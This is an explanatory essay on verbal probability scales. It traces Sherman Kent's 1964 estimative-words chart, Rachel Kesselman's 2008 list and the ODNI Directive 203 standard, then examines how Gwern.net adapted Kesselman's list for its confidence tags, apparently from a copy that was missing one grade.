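# Kesselman's List of Estimative Words and the Confidence Tags on Gwern.net

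## Sherman Kent's words of estimative probability

The Kesselman list is a short set of English probability words, such as "likely", each with a percentage range. Rachel Kesselman, a master's student at Mercyhurst College, proposed it in 2008 after counting the probability words in US intelligence estimates. The writer Gwern Branwen later adapted it into tags that show readers of gwern.net how likely an essay's main ideas are to be right. Both the list and the tags address a problem that Sherman Kent, a historian turned CIA analyst, ran into in 1951, when he found that people could agree on a probability word while having very different probabilities in mind.

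Kent met the problem in a National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes NIEs as the US intelligence agencies' most formal assessments of a national security issue. They forecast the likely course of events. The National Intelligence Council, which now produces them, dates the first to autumn 1950. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies negotiate the text, and the agency heads approve it before it goes to the President, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. An agency that disagrees can include its own view. Busy readers may read only the main conclusions, which are called "key judgments".

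In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, the Council's forerunner, did this work, according to Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* (2026). A Board of National Estimates, which included Kent, oversaw the drafting, and a committee of agency representatives under the Director of Central Intelligence gave final approval. A word in a key judgment therefore had to mean the same thing to many people before any policymaker saw it.

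### "A serious possibility"

On 20 March 1951 the office issued NIE-29, "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951". Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Moscow, and its Soviet-allied neighbors, which the estimate called the "Satellites", were building up their armies. The CIA's *YUGOSLAVIA*, a briefing paper from about May of that year, reproduces the estimate's concluding paragraph. The paragraph leaves open whether the Kremlin had decided to attack and describes three ways it might reason: that the Satellites could win without drawing in the West, that Western support for Yugoslavia would make the attack costly and risk a general war, or that a general war was acceptable anyway. It concludes that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility."

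In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that he personally put them at around 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of the Board the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between.

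The second discovery bothered Kent more than the first because it involved people who had worked on the sentence, not a reader who had no part in writing it. NIE-29 was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months appearing to agree on judgments without really agreeing.

Six weeks later, the agencies reviewed the estimate in light of new evidence, including a Bulgarian tank division and four infantry divisions along the Yugoslav border. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) still used "serious possibility" and said that the new developments gave it "added emphasis". A policymaker who had put the odds at 20 percent and one who had put them at 80 could both accept that statement without knowing how much to adjust their odds.

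Kent was writing thirteen years after the event about a small group of colleagues, so his figures are an anecdote, though a very good one. David Wark provided more systematic evidence in the same issue of the CIA's journal, with a survey of how intelligence officers and their readers understood such phrases.

### Five grades and their synonyms

Kent's remedy was a chart that gave numerical odds for each estimative word (a word or phrase that states how probable something is). He built it with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board. For the first version, they chose 11 phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability and then attached odds to each. Kent came to think this was the wrong order. Intelligence data was too inexact to support such fine distinctions between grades. Even in the rare case where an analyst could arrive at exact odds, no phrase would convey them exactly to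 a reader.

The second version started from the numbers and had five grades between certainty and impossibility. The ranges in the table below follow from Kent's margins, and the last column lists the synonyms he had accepted by 1964.

| Kent's odds | Range | Kent's term | Accepted synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | | Certainty | |
| 93%, give or take about 6% | 87–99% | Almost certain | virtually certain; all but certain; highly probable; highly likely; odds (or chances) overwhelming |
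| 75%, give or take about 12% | 63–87% | Probable | likely; we believe; we estimate |
| 50%, give or take about 10% | 40–60% | Chances about even | chances a little better (or less) than even |
| 30%, give or take about 10% | 20–40% | Probably not | improbable; unlikely; we believe that … not; we estimate that … not; we doubt; doubtful |
| 7%, give or take about 5% | 2–12% | Almost certainly not | virtually impossible; almost impossible; some slight chance; highly doubtful |
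| 0% | | Impossibility | |

The Board's answers on Yugoslavia ranged from the bottom of "probably not" to well inside "probable". Had the table been in force, the members would have had to pick a row and would have discovered that they disagreed. To members of any drafting committee, revealing such disagreement seems the more immediate use of the table, since it helps them even if no outside reader looks at the percentages.

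Kent's ranges don't fit together neatly. "Almost certain" and "probable" meet at 87 percent, and "chances about even" and "probably not" meet at 40 percent, so an estimate at either point has two correct names. No term covers 60 to 63 percent or 12 to 20 percent. Kent qualified every margin with "about," which can excuse the first gap but hardly the second, which includes the roughly 17 percent chance of rolling a six with a fair die.

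Kent's own explanation of the table does not quite match it either. In a note to readers, he says "unlikely" means the chances are about three to one against. For example, if an estimate called it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was around a 25 percent chance that he would. In the table, however, "unlikely" is in the row centered on 30 percent. Since 25 percent is within that row's range, the explanation is more imprecise than contradictory. The mismatch comes from treating "unlikely" as the exact reverse of "probable" (75 percent for, 25 against), which the table does not do.

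Kent saw two other difficulties. First, a 30 percent chance of something dangerous matters a great deal, but an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than he intends. Kent could only recommend using more words. Second, if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which no writer intends. Kent would have ruled that "likely" alone expresses the odds and that adding "we believe" does not change them.

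### "Possible" without odds

Kent's table has no row for "possible" because he used the word for everything between certainty and impossibility. In his racetrack example, any of ten horses could possibly win, even one with three legs, though the odds against it are overwhelming. A bettor who has grounds for odds should give them. Intelligence officers often have no such grounds, because the other side hides its plans or has not yet made them. If the matter is important, the analyst should write that it is possible without adding how likely it is. The reader then knows to plan for a contingency whose odds nobody can state, unless earlier uses of "possible" for unimportant matters have taught him to ignore the word.

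This led to what Kent called his first cardinal rule, that "possible" and its cognates must never take a modifier. "Serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "just possible" suggest odds while using a word he had reserved for cases without odds. The rule also covered the accepted substitutes ("conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps"), so it ruled out "might well" and "barely conceivable".

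Kent conceded that ordinary speakers use "possible" differently, to mean a low probability, perhaps below 40 or 30 or 20 percent. He disliked this usage but thought its meaning clear enough. Problems arose when writers used adjectives to move a word normally at the bottom of the scale toward the top, as the drafters of NIE-29 had done.

Specialists who defined their terms carefully also disagreed with Kent and with one another. Photo-interpreters, the analysts who identify objects in reconnaissance pictures, wrote "possible" when one function for a building or site was reasonable and more likely than the others they had considered. That is close to Kent's "probable", and their "probable" was close to his "almost certain". A grading system for field reports put "possibly true" in the middle of its scale, between "probably true" and "doubtful". Each vocabulary made sense to the people trained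 in it, but not to a policymaker who received documents from all of them.

### Poets and mathematicians

Some of Kent's colleagues thought the project misconceived. He called them "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted that he meant the name somewhat disapprovingly. One of them answered that Kent was no mathematician and was more like the sociologists who use artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. He also defended rhetoric, and thought it would be handy to keep using "may well" and "just possible" as loosely as people do in conversation.

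The poets defended sentences such as "Khrushchev may well have had such and such in mind" for cases where the evidence does not support "probably" but a bare "may" loses something the writer wants to convey. Kent replied that the missing element is a hint of odds, worded so that nobody has to stand behind it. He considered this a fudge and thought the writer should cut the "well" or the whole sentence. The poets invited him to write something that fudged nothing.

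Kent had no answer to their other argument, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers. An analyst may carefully use "probable" to mean about 75 percent, but the reader will still give the word whatever meaning he usually gives it. "I realize the truth in the above," Kent wrote; "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." Even a well-designed table would not answer this objection, because it is a factual claim about readers.

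CIA officers showed the table on slides to War College audiences, a few offices pasted it on their walls, and a retired general, Washington Platt, printed a version in a 1957 book on intelligence. Enthusiasts wanted it on the inside back cover of every NIE. Other colleagues ignored it or laughed at it, and Foster, Kent's one solid ally, left early. The accepted synonyms also kept multiplying, partly because senior men wrote their own and nobody at the drafting level would tell the Director that his phrase was not permissible. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his associates.

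Kent's table remained in some use after 1964. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014) quotes Kent's later recollection that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's analysis service, printed the table inside the cover of its estimates and kept to the vocabulary. It also quotes a memo from about 1982 whose author recalled the charts as general guidance "for a time" but thought that the poets were dominant again. US agencies have since adopted a similar official scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Its seven bands run from 1 to 99 percent with no gaps. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, so an event at 58 percent, "about even" for Kent, is now "likely".

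### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

Kent's table deals with likelihood, which is how probable the writer thinks an event or claim is. Analysts now separately rate analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. The usual levels are high, moderate and low. Marchio reproduces the official definitions, in which high confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid answer, and low confidence means doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information.

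Kent's essay doesn't discuss confidence in this sense, but its opening example shows the difference. An officer is briefing on a reconnaissance flight over a country that Kent calls "the Blanks". The photographs show a new airfield, and the officer says that it is "almost certainly" military, because every aircraft on it is military and the layout matches known bases. He adds that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways for strategic bombers and that "sooner or later they probably will." Kent notes that the officer has almost no evidence for this, only the logic of the situation, and that the Blanks may not have decided yet. In present-day terms, the officer judges longer runways likely but has low confidence in that judgment, which one good report from inside the Blanks' air ministry could overturn.

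In 1976 the DIA tried rating each judgment with a percentage for its probability and a letter from A to C for confidence in the source material. According to Marchio, 128 of the 750 readers the agency surveyed replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, which the agency then dropped. The ODNI standards require analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment, but forbid putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

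Probability and confidence are not wholly independent. A 2019 discussion paper that ODNI released in 2024 calls them "separate but not separable". It accepts "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but rejects "almost certainly" with low confidence as nonsense. That seems right, because a probability close to 100 percent already implies strong grounds, while "probably" leaves room for weak ones.

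Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If an office calls a hundred events "probable" in Kent's sense, about 75 of them should happen. Attaching numbers to words makes calibration possible to check but does not produce it. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951. The Board member who put the chance of invasion at 20 percent had given that outcome an 80 percent chance, and Kent had given it 35 percent, so the result favors the Board member by a factor of a little over two, which is weak evidence about either man's judgment. Stronger evidence requires a long record, which is tedious to keep. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time of the percentage experiment, told Marchio that the numbers had not always worked well, in part because the agency never consistently tracked which judgments had turned out to be accurate.

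## Kesselman's study and her list of words

Rachel Kesselman began by finding out which words analysts had used, whereas Kent wanted to tell them which words to use. For her thesis, *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008), she counted 50 estimative words in the key judgments of NIEs from the 1950s to the 2000s. She then proposed her own list, based partly on the counts and partly on earlier research into how people interpret such words.

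Her supervisor was Kristan Wheaton, a professor of intelligence studies who taught his students to use estimative words. He described her results in *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008), a post on his blog, Sources and Methods.

### Fifty words in 120 estimates

Kesselman took 20 NIEs from each of six decades, 120 in all. She looked separately at three kinds of expression: English modals (verbs such as "will" and "may"), terms that convey an analytical assessment, and the words the National Intelligence Council was using as of 2006.

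Foreknowledge's magazine feature *Analysts’ judgement of probability* (2012) reprints the Council's explanation of its words from the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program. The scale runs from "remote" through "very unlikely", "unlikely", "even chance", "probably" or "likely" and "very likely" up to "almost certainly". The Council gave no percentages and meant the scale only as a rough guide to how the terms relate to each other. Analysts were to write "may" or "might" when they could not assess the likelihood, which is close to Kent's use of "possible". They were to write "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event with consequences serious enough to mention, a case for which Kent had found no good word.

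According to Wheaton's post, there were nine approved words. Kesselman found that analysts had relied on two of them, "probably" and "likely", and had used the others rarely or never. The Council had only recently settled its list, so an analyst in 1955 could not have followed it. But the Council treated "probably" and "likely" as synonyms, so for nearly 60 years analysts had mostly used one step of what became a seven-step scale.

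Kesselman also reports that only 13 of the 50 words were "statistically significant", but the phrase alone doesn't make clear what she was comparing. Wheaton mentions that Kesselman found no significant variation in the use of "will" across the decades, so the 13 are probably the words whose frequency did change. If so, the result is about how often the words were used and doesn't mean that those 13 were clearer or more accurate than the rest. Some of the other 37 may have been too rare for 20 estimates per decade to reveal a trend. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 50 tests would produce two or three significant words by chance, far fewer than 13.

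Kesselman concluded from the low counts and the wide variety of words that analysts had been inconsistent in how they conveyed their assessments. That is fair as a claim about vocabulary, but a word count can't show whether analysts meant the same thing by the same words. In NIE-29, for instance, a count would have included the phrase "serious possibility" but missed the drafters' disagreement about what odds it meant.

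### The objection to "will"

"Will" was by far the most common of the 50 words. Kesselman counted it 717 times in an estimative sense, as in "X will happen", or about six times per estimate. She thought this was a problem because intelligence should never be presented as 100 percent certain.

Wheaton agreed, and compared the figure with a remark by Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA. When an investment banker asked Hayden to rate American intelligence from 1 to 10, he replied that the scale stopped at 7, because nobody asks intelligence agencies questions that can be answered with more confidence than that. He added that "we cannot claim certainty for our judgments." Wheaton wondered why, in that case, analysts kept writing "will".

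A former analyst with 20 years' experience, who had contributed to NIEs in the 1990s and drafted a minor one, replied in the comments that he had always felt analysts owed their customers clear-cut judgments. Even when the information was muddled, he felt they owed a best guess without any "on the one hand/on the other hand", and he thought many if not most of his colleagues agreed. Wheaton accepted the obligation but said analysts should meet it by pairing an appropriate estimative word with a statement of analytic confidence. He was still teaching young analysts a version of this formula more than a decade later, in a Sources and Methods (2019) post.

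Wheaton seems right about this. "An attack is likely" is a clear judgment, since the analyst has taken a side and a policymaker can act on it. "An attack will occur" adds only the claim that the analyst can't be wrong, even though the commenter himself described a business with "a lot of noise and few, weak signals." But his comment helps explain why the habit lasted. An analyst who writes "will" may feel he is being forthright and hardly notice that he is claiming certainty.

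How much harm "will" does depends on how readers interpret it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in Kent's journal, reports a CIA survey in which analysts and policy readers most often put "will" at 100 percent. But on a UK Ministry of Defence scale printed in Foreknowledge, "will" means anything above 90 percent. By that definition, about 70 of the 717 predictions could have failed without anyone misusing the word.

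Kesselman didn't compare the estimates with later events, so she didn't check how many failed. Mike Lyden studied accuracy in a separate thesis. According to Wheaton in *Looking at the Fine Print*, Lyden found that estimates with words of probability were accurate about 75 percent of the time, and those with words of certainty only about 50 percent. If the rate for words of certainty was similar in Kesselman's sample, the problem with "will" was much more than a matter of style, and even the British definition couldn't justify it. The comparison is rough, since analysts may have used the two kinds of wording for different kinds of questions.

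### How she built the list

For her literature review, Kesselman read research from business, linguistics and medicine as well as intelligence. Medicine was the encouraging case, because words such as "likely", "remote" and "probably" had acquired more or less fixed meanings there. She attributed this to "legal ramifications", while Wheaton, in an earlier post on Sources and Methods, credited pressure from the insurance industry on what doctors tell patients about their prognosis. Either way, people outside the profession had given doctors a reason to agree on meanings, which was help that Kent never had.

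According to Wheaton, Kesselman picked words that seemed to have the most consistent meanings to users. Her abstract adds that the list takes account of both the literature and her counts. The counts can't have helped her much in setting the percentages, however. Analysts wrote "likely" often, which is a reason to keep the word, but its frequency doesn't determine whether its range should start at 56 percent or 60. She had to depend on the literature and her own judgment for that.

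Kesselman's list has seven ranges between certainty and impossibility. The middle one covers ten whole percentages, and each of the others covers 14 or 15. She seems to have put the words in order and divided the scale among them more or less evenly. Ordinary speakers don't space the words this way. Wheaton asked his students to put numbers on eight of the Council's words, which would be about 12 points apart if equally spaced. He found that the vast majority of students assigned their numbers by intuition, with little regard for the spacing.

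Wheaton had raised the main difficulty with such ranges a few months earlier, while advising Kesselman. In *Part 1* (2008) of a Sources and Methods series, he criticized Kent and a 2007 US military manual, *Joint Intelligence*, for simply declaring what the words meant, despite considerable evidence that people don't think about them so rigidly. The criticism applies to Kesselman's list too. But he also thought that decision-makers wanted something of the kind. Another Mercyhurst student, Jen Wozny, had looked at what more than 40 decision-makers in national security, business and law enforcement wanted from intelligence, and clarity and consistency of language kept coming up.

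One small result from his classroom suggests that people can learn a scale. When he averaged the answers of one class of 18, he was surprised that the averages fell close to an evenly spaced line, apart from a few outliers. He guessed that Mercyhurst's insistence on good estimative words had calibrated the students' usage. He may be right, but one class of 18 is weak evidence, and the policymakers who read NIEs haven't had the same training.

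Kesselman gave each band a single term, which at least avoids the many synonyms that overwhelmed Kent's table. This meant leaving out "probably", one of the two words analysts relied on most, as well as "will". Her list has a row for certainty at 100 percent, which is odd given her objection to "will", but Kent's table has the same row, and it may only mark the end of the scale.

Her middle term, "chances a little better [or less]", also comes from Kent. It shortens "chances a little better (or less) than even", which he had accepted as a synonym for "chances about even". It works less well as the name of a range, because a writer has to choose "better" or "less", which puts the estimate on one side of 50 percent, although the range of 46 to 55 percent covers both sides.

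### Three scales side by side

The table compares Kesselman's list with Kent's and with the current US standard in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The nearest equivalent is in parentheses where another scale lacks her term. Her list has nine entries, although a faulty copy without the "almost certain" row has circulated online.

| Kesselman's term | Kesselman | Kent | ODNI, Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
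| Certainty | 100% | 100% | no term |
| Almost certain | 86–99% | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Highly likely | 71–85% | 87–99% | 80–95% ("very likely") |
| Likely | 56–70% | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| Chances a little better [or less] | 46–55% | 40–60% | 45–55% ("roughly even chance") |
| Unlikely | 31–45% | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Highly unlikely | 16–30% | 2–12% ("highly doubtful") | 5–20% ("very unlikely") |
| Remote | 1–15% | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | 1–5% |
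| Impossibility | 0% | 0% | no term |

The most serious disagreement is over "highly likely". Kent treated it as a synonym for "almost certain", so it starts at 87 percent on his table, while Kesselman's range stops at 85, so the two don't overlap. If a writer following Kesselman uses the phrase for a 75 percent chance (odds of 3 to 1), a reader using Kent's table will take it to mean about 93 percent (roughly 13 to 1). ODNI's terms don't include "highly likely". The closest are "very likely" and "highly probable", whose range of 80 to 95 percent overlaps both Kent's and Kesselman's.

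The three scales differ less on "likely". All of them use it for chances between 63 and 70 percent, but they diverge above that. A 75 percent chance is at the center of Kent's range and is "likely" under the directive, but Kesselman calls it "highly likely". At 85 percent, Kent would still say "likely", while ODNI would say "very likely".

The three lists' ranges for "unlikely" overlap only from 31 to 40 percent, which excludes the 25 percent chance in Kent's own U-2 example. ODNI would also call a 25 percent chance "unlikely", but Kesselman would call it "highly unlikely". A reader who confused her list with either of the others would take many warnings to be milder or stronger than the writer intended, depending on which list the writer used.

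Her even spacing solves one of Kent's problems by giving every whole percentage exactly one name. The chance of rolling a six, which fell into a gap in his table, is "highly unlikely" in hers. The directive's bands share endpoints, so an 80 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

Even spacing is a drawback at the ends of the scale, where a few percentage points change the odds a great deal. Kesselman's "remote" covers everything from 99 to 1 against to less than 6 to 1 against, and a policymaker judging the risk of an attack would want to know where in that range it falls. ODNI's "remote" ends at 5 percent, or 19 to 1 against. Events at the bottom of Kesselman's range for "almost certain" have about a one in seven chance of not happening, compared with one in twenty at the bottom of ODNI's.

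The directive also gives analysts two sets of terms for the same ranges. For example, it pairs "very unlikely" with "highly improbable", "likely" with "probable", and "almost certain" with "nearly certain". ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set. Analysts who mix them must state in a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

### A proposal and a standard

The scale in Directive 203 dates from 2 January 2015. ODNI's later technical amendments deal with the office that hears complaints about analysis and with annual training, and leave the percentages unchanged. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes 203, under a notice that the agencies' policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows amendments as late as March 2025 and no replacement for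 203. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined how well military intelligence centers and US Cyber Command trained their people in the directive and put it into practice.

Analysts don't always use the official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" but left out the percentages, because they found seven grades cumbersome. The writer would cut the scale to four grades and use "possible" for 30 to 50 percent, a use Kent would have objected to. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Kesselman's finding that analysts with many words available mostly use a couple of them.

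Kesselman's list was unofficial, and she called it "a step in the right direction." In a passage that Foreknowledge quotes, she wrote that it "will likely be tweaked by others in the community"; on her scale, "likely" means a 56 to 70 percent chance. She wrote that the best outcome would be for the Council and the agencies to consider her scale and develop several more versions of their own, until their employees agreed on clear-cut words they were all willing to use.

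Nine years later, in August 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan retold Kent's story on Econlib and passed on his son Tristan's suggestion that every serious book should open with a glossary of the probabilities its author attaches to words. In Caplan's own glossary, "likely" meant anything above 51 percent and "highly likely" anything above 80 percent. Gwern Branwen commented that the intelligence agencies, "the CIA specifically", already had a standardized set of terms, the Kesselman list, and linked to a copy of the thesis on gwern.net.

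The agencies did have a standard, as Gwern said, but it was Directive 203, not Kesselman's list. The directive had been in force for more than two years, and none of its seven ranges matches any of hers. It also requires analysts to use its terms, so an analyst who followed Kesselman in 2017 and wrote "highly likely" would have broken the rules.

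## Status, confidence and importance on Gwern.net

Kesselman meant her list for analysts who forecast events, but Gwern uses it to rate whole essays, on a site where an essay can stay unfinished for decades. *About This Website* calls this plan "Long Content". Most blog posts get a few readers on one weekday and are then forgotten, and Gwern wanted instead to write pages that one person could keep improving for 60 years. Gwern decided to get through this daunting task by never starting it and instead keeping "perpetual drafts, which one tweaks from time to time." One page answers questions about dual n-back, a memory exercise that, according to a 2008 report in *Wired*, raised IQ substantially. Another collects notes on the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. Gwern had been discussing the series since 2004 and once predicted finishing the notes by 2020.

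By November 2022 the site's source files held more than 4.38 million words. A page that is just a collection of links can look much like one that took ten years to write. The date at the top doesn't help much, since Gwern may have recently added a section to an essay whose main idea no longer convinces anyone, including Gwern. Even the intended reader has this problem, because Gwern writes mainly for a future self "who is intelligent and interested, but has forgotten."

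The house style makes labels more necessary. In the 2026 *Manual of Style*, Gwern says that the prose should avoid hedging, even at the risk of claiming too much. Readers then have to rely on a label at the top of the page to learn how confident he is.

### The three tags

The status tag describes how complete a page is. *About This Website* gives it four values: "notes" for a pile of links and snippets, "draft" for a page with some structure and a coherent thesis, "in progress" for a well-developed draft, and "finished" for a page that needs no more work unless new material turns up. *Manual of Style* adds "abandoned" and "obsolete", which don't fit neatly on a scale of completion because a page can be both finished and obsolete.

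The confidence tag gives Gwern's view of how well supported an essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. It has eight grades: "certain", "highly likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "highly unlikely", "remote" and "impossible". Three other values replace the grade on pages where a probability would make little sense: "log" for collections of data or links, "emotional" for personal or reflective writing, and "fiction" for stories and poems.

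The importance tag runs from 0 to 10 and rates how much the topic matters to Gwern, the intended reader (Gwern's future self) or the world. Gwern ranked the pages with Resorter, a program that sorts items based on its user's pairwise comparisons, and then divided the ranking into deciles, or tenths. A 10 therefore means that a topic ranks near the top of Gwern's own pages, not that it is important in absolute terms.

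The tags can vary independently. Visitors who request an address that doesn't exist see *404 Not Found* (2009), which contains a short poem and a list of popular pages. Its status is "finished", its confidence is "log" and its importance is 0, because the page is complete but makes no claims and matters little. *Manual of Style* is "in progress" and "certain", which would be strange for a theory but makes sense here because Gwern decides the site's rules and can hardly be wrong about what they are.

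Importance is rated separately from status and confidence. Gwern gives embryo selection for traits such as intelligence as an example of a 10, and a small self-experiment with a nootropic (a substance taken to improve thinking) as a 0 or 1. The self-experiment would still rate that low if it were finished and its result highly likely. Gwern also notes that an idea may be worth writing about even if it is very wrong, and that an unlikely one may be worth examining if the payoff is large enough. A single quality score would hide the importance of such an essay. With separate tags, Gwern can rate its confidence "remote" and its importance 10, and readers can decide whether to read it.

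*Manual of Style* has no importance tag. The program that builds the site, which Gwern (2010) wrote and still maintains, fills in missing tags with "notes" for status, "log" for confidence and 0 for importance. A 0 can therefore mean that the topic is trivial, that the page is part of the site's machinery, or that Gwern never rated it. "Log" is also ambiguous, since an essay that Gwern forgot to rate would count as a collection of data. The program also checks tags against lists of permitted values, which makes it harder to introduce a new synonym than it was in Kent's office.

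### muflax's markers

Gwern says the idea for the confidence tag was stolen from muflax, a blogger who put an "epistemic state" at the head of each text. muflax (2011) explained in *Epistemic State* that they didn't want to throw away old texts after changing their mind, but that readers might assume the author still endorsed an unmarked text. The epistemic states recorded whether muflax still believed a text, believed only part of it, or had never believed it.

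That page has its own markers, "finished" and "believed", so muflax was already separating the state of the writing from the author's attitude to it. muflax thought it very valuable to notice a change of mind, and was unwilling to claim to be agnostic about everything. Fiction was a difficult case, because muflax believed some aspects of it but still advised readers not to base their world-view on it.

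Gwern kept "log", "emotional" and "fiction", and quotes muflax's descriptions of the first two. A log records what happened "without any judgment or reflection". Emotional writing comes from ideas mixed with a feeling that the writer had to put into words before they could examine it. Gwern replaced muflax's other markers with a subjective probability.

A probability is more informative than "believed", which could cover anything from a hunch to near-certainty. But muflax's markers described an author's relationship to an older text, which Gwern's grades leave out by giving only the current estimate. If an essay is "unlikely", Gwern may have given up on an idea that once seemed right, or may have been exploring an improbable idea from the start. The newer status "obsolete" may recover part of this history. Gwern's rule of explaining major errors and obsolete material where they occur in the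 text also helps.

### Gwern's first scale

The probability words came out of a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and rationality. It began with a post about Lojban, a constructed language that has words for marking how a speaker knows something. One such word marks an observation, for instance, and another an opinion. The post proposed a new one, "bei'e", for marking how probable the speaker thinks a statement is, measured in decibels:

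decibels = 10 × log₁₀(odds in favor)

Even odds are 0 decibels, 10 to 1 odds are 10 decibels, and 100 to 1 odds are 20. Every 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten, and odds against a statement give negative numbers.

Gwern tried to do the same in English. The draft covered only 50 to 100 percent, because a writer could negate the words to get the other half ("unlikely" for "likely"). It had 12 grades between "possible", at 50 percent, and "certain". The table shows some of them with the corresponding words from Kesselman's list.

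| Decibels | Odds | Probability | Gwern's draft | Kesselman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | possible | chances a little better [or less] |
| 1 | 5 to 4 | 55.7% | likely | likely |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 66.6% | quite likely | likely |
| 5 | 3 to 1 | 76% | highly likely | highly likely |
| 7 | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | probable | highly likely |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | very probable | almost certain |
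| 20 | 99 to 1 | 99% | extremely probable | almost certain |

At 7 decibels, Gwern switched from "likely" to "probable" to reuse the same modifiers, so "somewhat probable" meant a higher probability (86 percent) than "extremely likely" (80 percent). Another commenter, who thought "likely" and "probable" meant the same thing, found this very unintuitive. Kent would have too, since he accepted the two words as synonyms. The commenter recommended Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun's 2003 review of research on verbal probabilities, which cites several earlier attempts at a standard list.

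Gwern read the papers and decided that Kesselman's scale was still the best available, and simpler than the decibel scheme. The scale seemed a little crude, but few people would rank its words in the wrong order. Gwern made flashcards to memorize it.

Gwern originally planned to make the informal probabilities throughout gwern.net's text follow one scheme. This approach is closer to "bei'e", which a speaker attaches to a word or sentence, than to a tag that covers a whole page.

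### The missing grade

The first copy of Kesselman's list to appear in the discussion contained errors. It gave "highly likely" as 86 to 99 percent, which is her range for "almost certain", and left out "almost certain", so no term covered 71 to 85 percent. Whoever made the copy had probably paired the word from one row with the number from an adjacent row. The copy also started "highly unlikely" at 13 percent instead of 16, so it overlapped with "remote". Someone pointed out the mistakes in a reply and gave the correct list.

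Gwern.net's list still has no "almost certain". Its eight grades match the eight rows of the faulty copy, except for the new word in the middle and small changes of form, such as "certain" for "certainty". *Belief*, a page on Issa Rice's website, has an earlier version of Gwern's explanation, from when the tag was called "belief", which already lists the same eight words.

The evidence that the faulty copy caused the omission is indirect but fairly strong. Gwern explains the change to the middle term and mentions no other departure from Kesselman. Someone who had deliberately cut one of her grades would probably have mentioned that too. However, Gwern may have seen the correction, preferred a shorter list and not bothered to explain.

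The omission matters most for an essay with the tag "highly likely". Gwern's list has no percentages, so a reader who wants one has to look up Kesselman's. By her thesis, the essay's ideas have a 71 to 85 percent chance of being right, so about 15 to 29 out of a hundred such essays should turn out wrong. By the faulty copy, only about 1 to 14 should. Gwern may also use "highly likely" for everything between "likely" and "certain", in which case the number could be anywhere from 1 to 29.

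The decibel draft put "highly likely" at 76 percent, which is within Kesselman's real range, so the correct list may be closer to how Gwern naturally used the phrase. But Gwern memorized the scale from flashcards, and if the cards had the faulty numbers, that usage may have changed.

If Gwern thinks an essay is 95 percent likely to be right, Kesselman's term for this is "almost certain". The closest tags on gwern.net are "highly likely", which is too weak, and "certain", which is too strong. In the LessWrong discussion, Gwern had wanted "certain" and "impossible" to stand apart from the other words, on the grounds that 100 and 0 percent aren't really probabilities. Without "almost certain", it is more tempting to use "certain" as the top grade of an ordinary scale.

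The list is now also lopsided, with two grades between "certain" and the middle and three between the middle and "impossible". Most authors would get more use out of an extra grade at the top, because they mainly publish things they believe. Gwern can distinguish an idea with a 10 percent chance of being right ("remote") from one with a 25 percent chance ("highly unlikely"), but has no separate words for 90 and 75 percent.

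### "Possible" at 50 percent

Gwern made the other change deliberately, preferring "possible" to Kesselman's "chances a little better [or less]". The decibel draft already had "possible" at 50 percent, so the preference didn't begin as a fix to her list. Her phrase would make a poor tag, but Kent had reserved "possible" for cases where the analyst can't give any odds, and Gwern uses it for odds of about one to one.

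A commenter on LessWrong objected that "possible" can suggest a middling chance or mean only that something isn't impossible, which is true of anything with a probability of 1 percent or more. The commenter thought an even chance deserved a stronger term and suggested "entirely possible". The reply was that "entirely possible" didn't suggest 50–50 either, so there was no reason to add it.

That rules out the suggested phrase but doesn't answer the objection. In an example from Teigen and Brun's review, a doctor who tells a patient that a cure is "possible" may mean a 5 percent chance, and the patient may take it to mean 70 percent. Someone who sees "possible" at the top of an essay could likewise take it to mean that Gwern doesn't rule the idea out. The full list makes the meaning clearer by placing "possible" between "likely" and "unlikely", but the reader has to look it up. "Even chance",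 which the National Intelligence Council used, would have been short enough for a tag and hard to misread.

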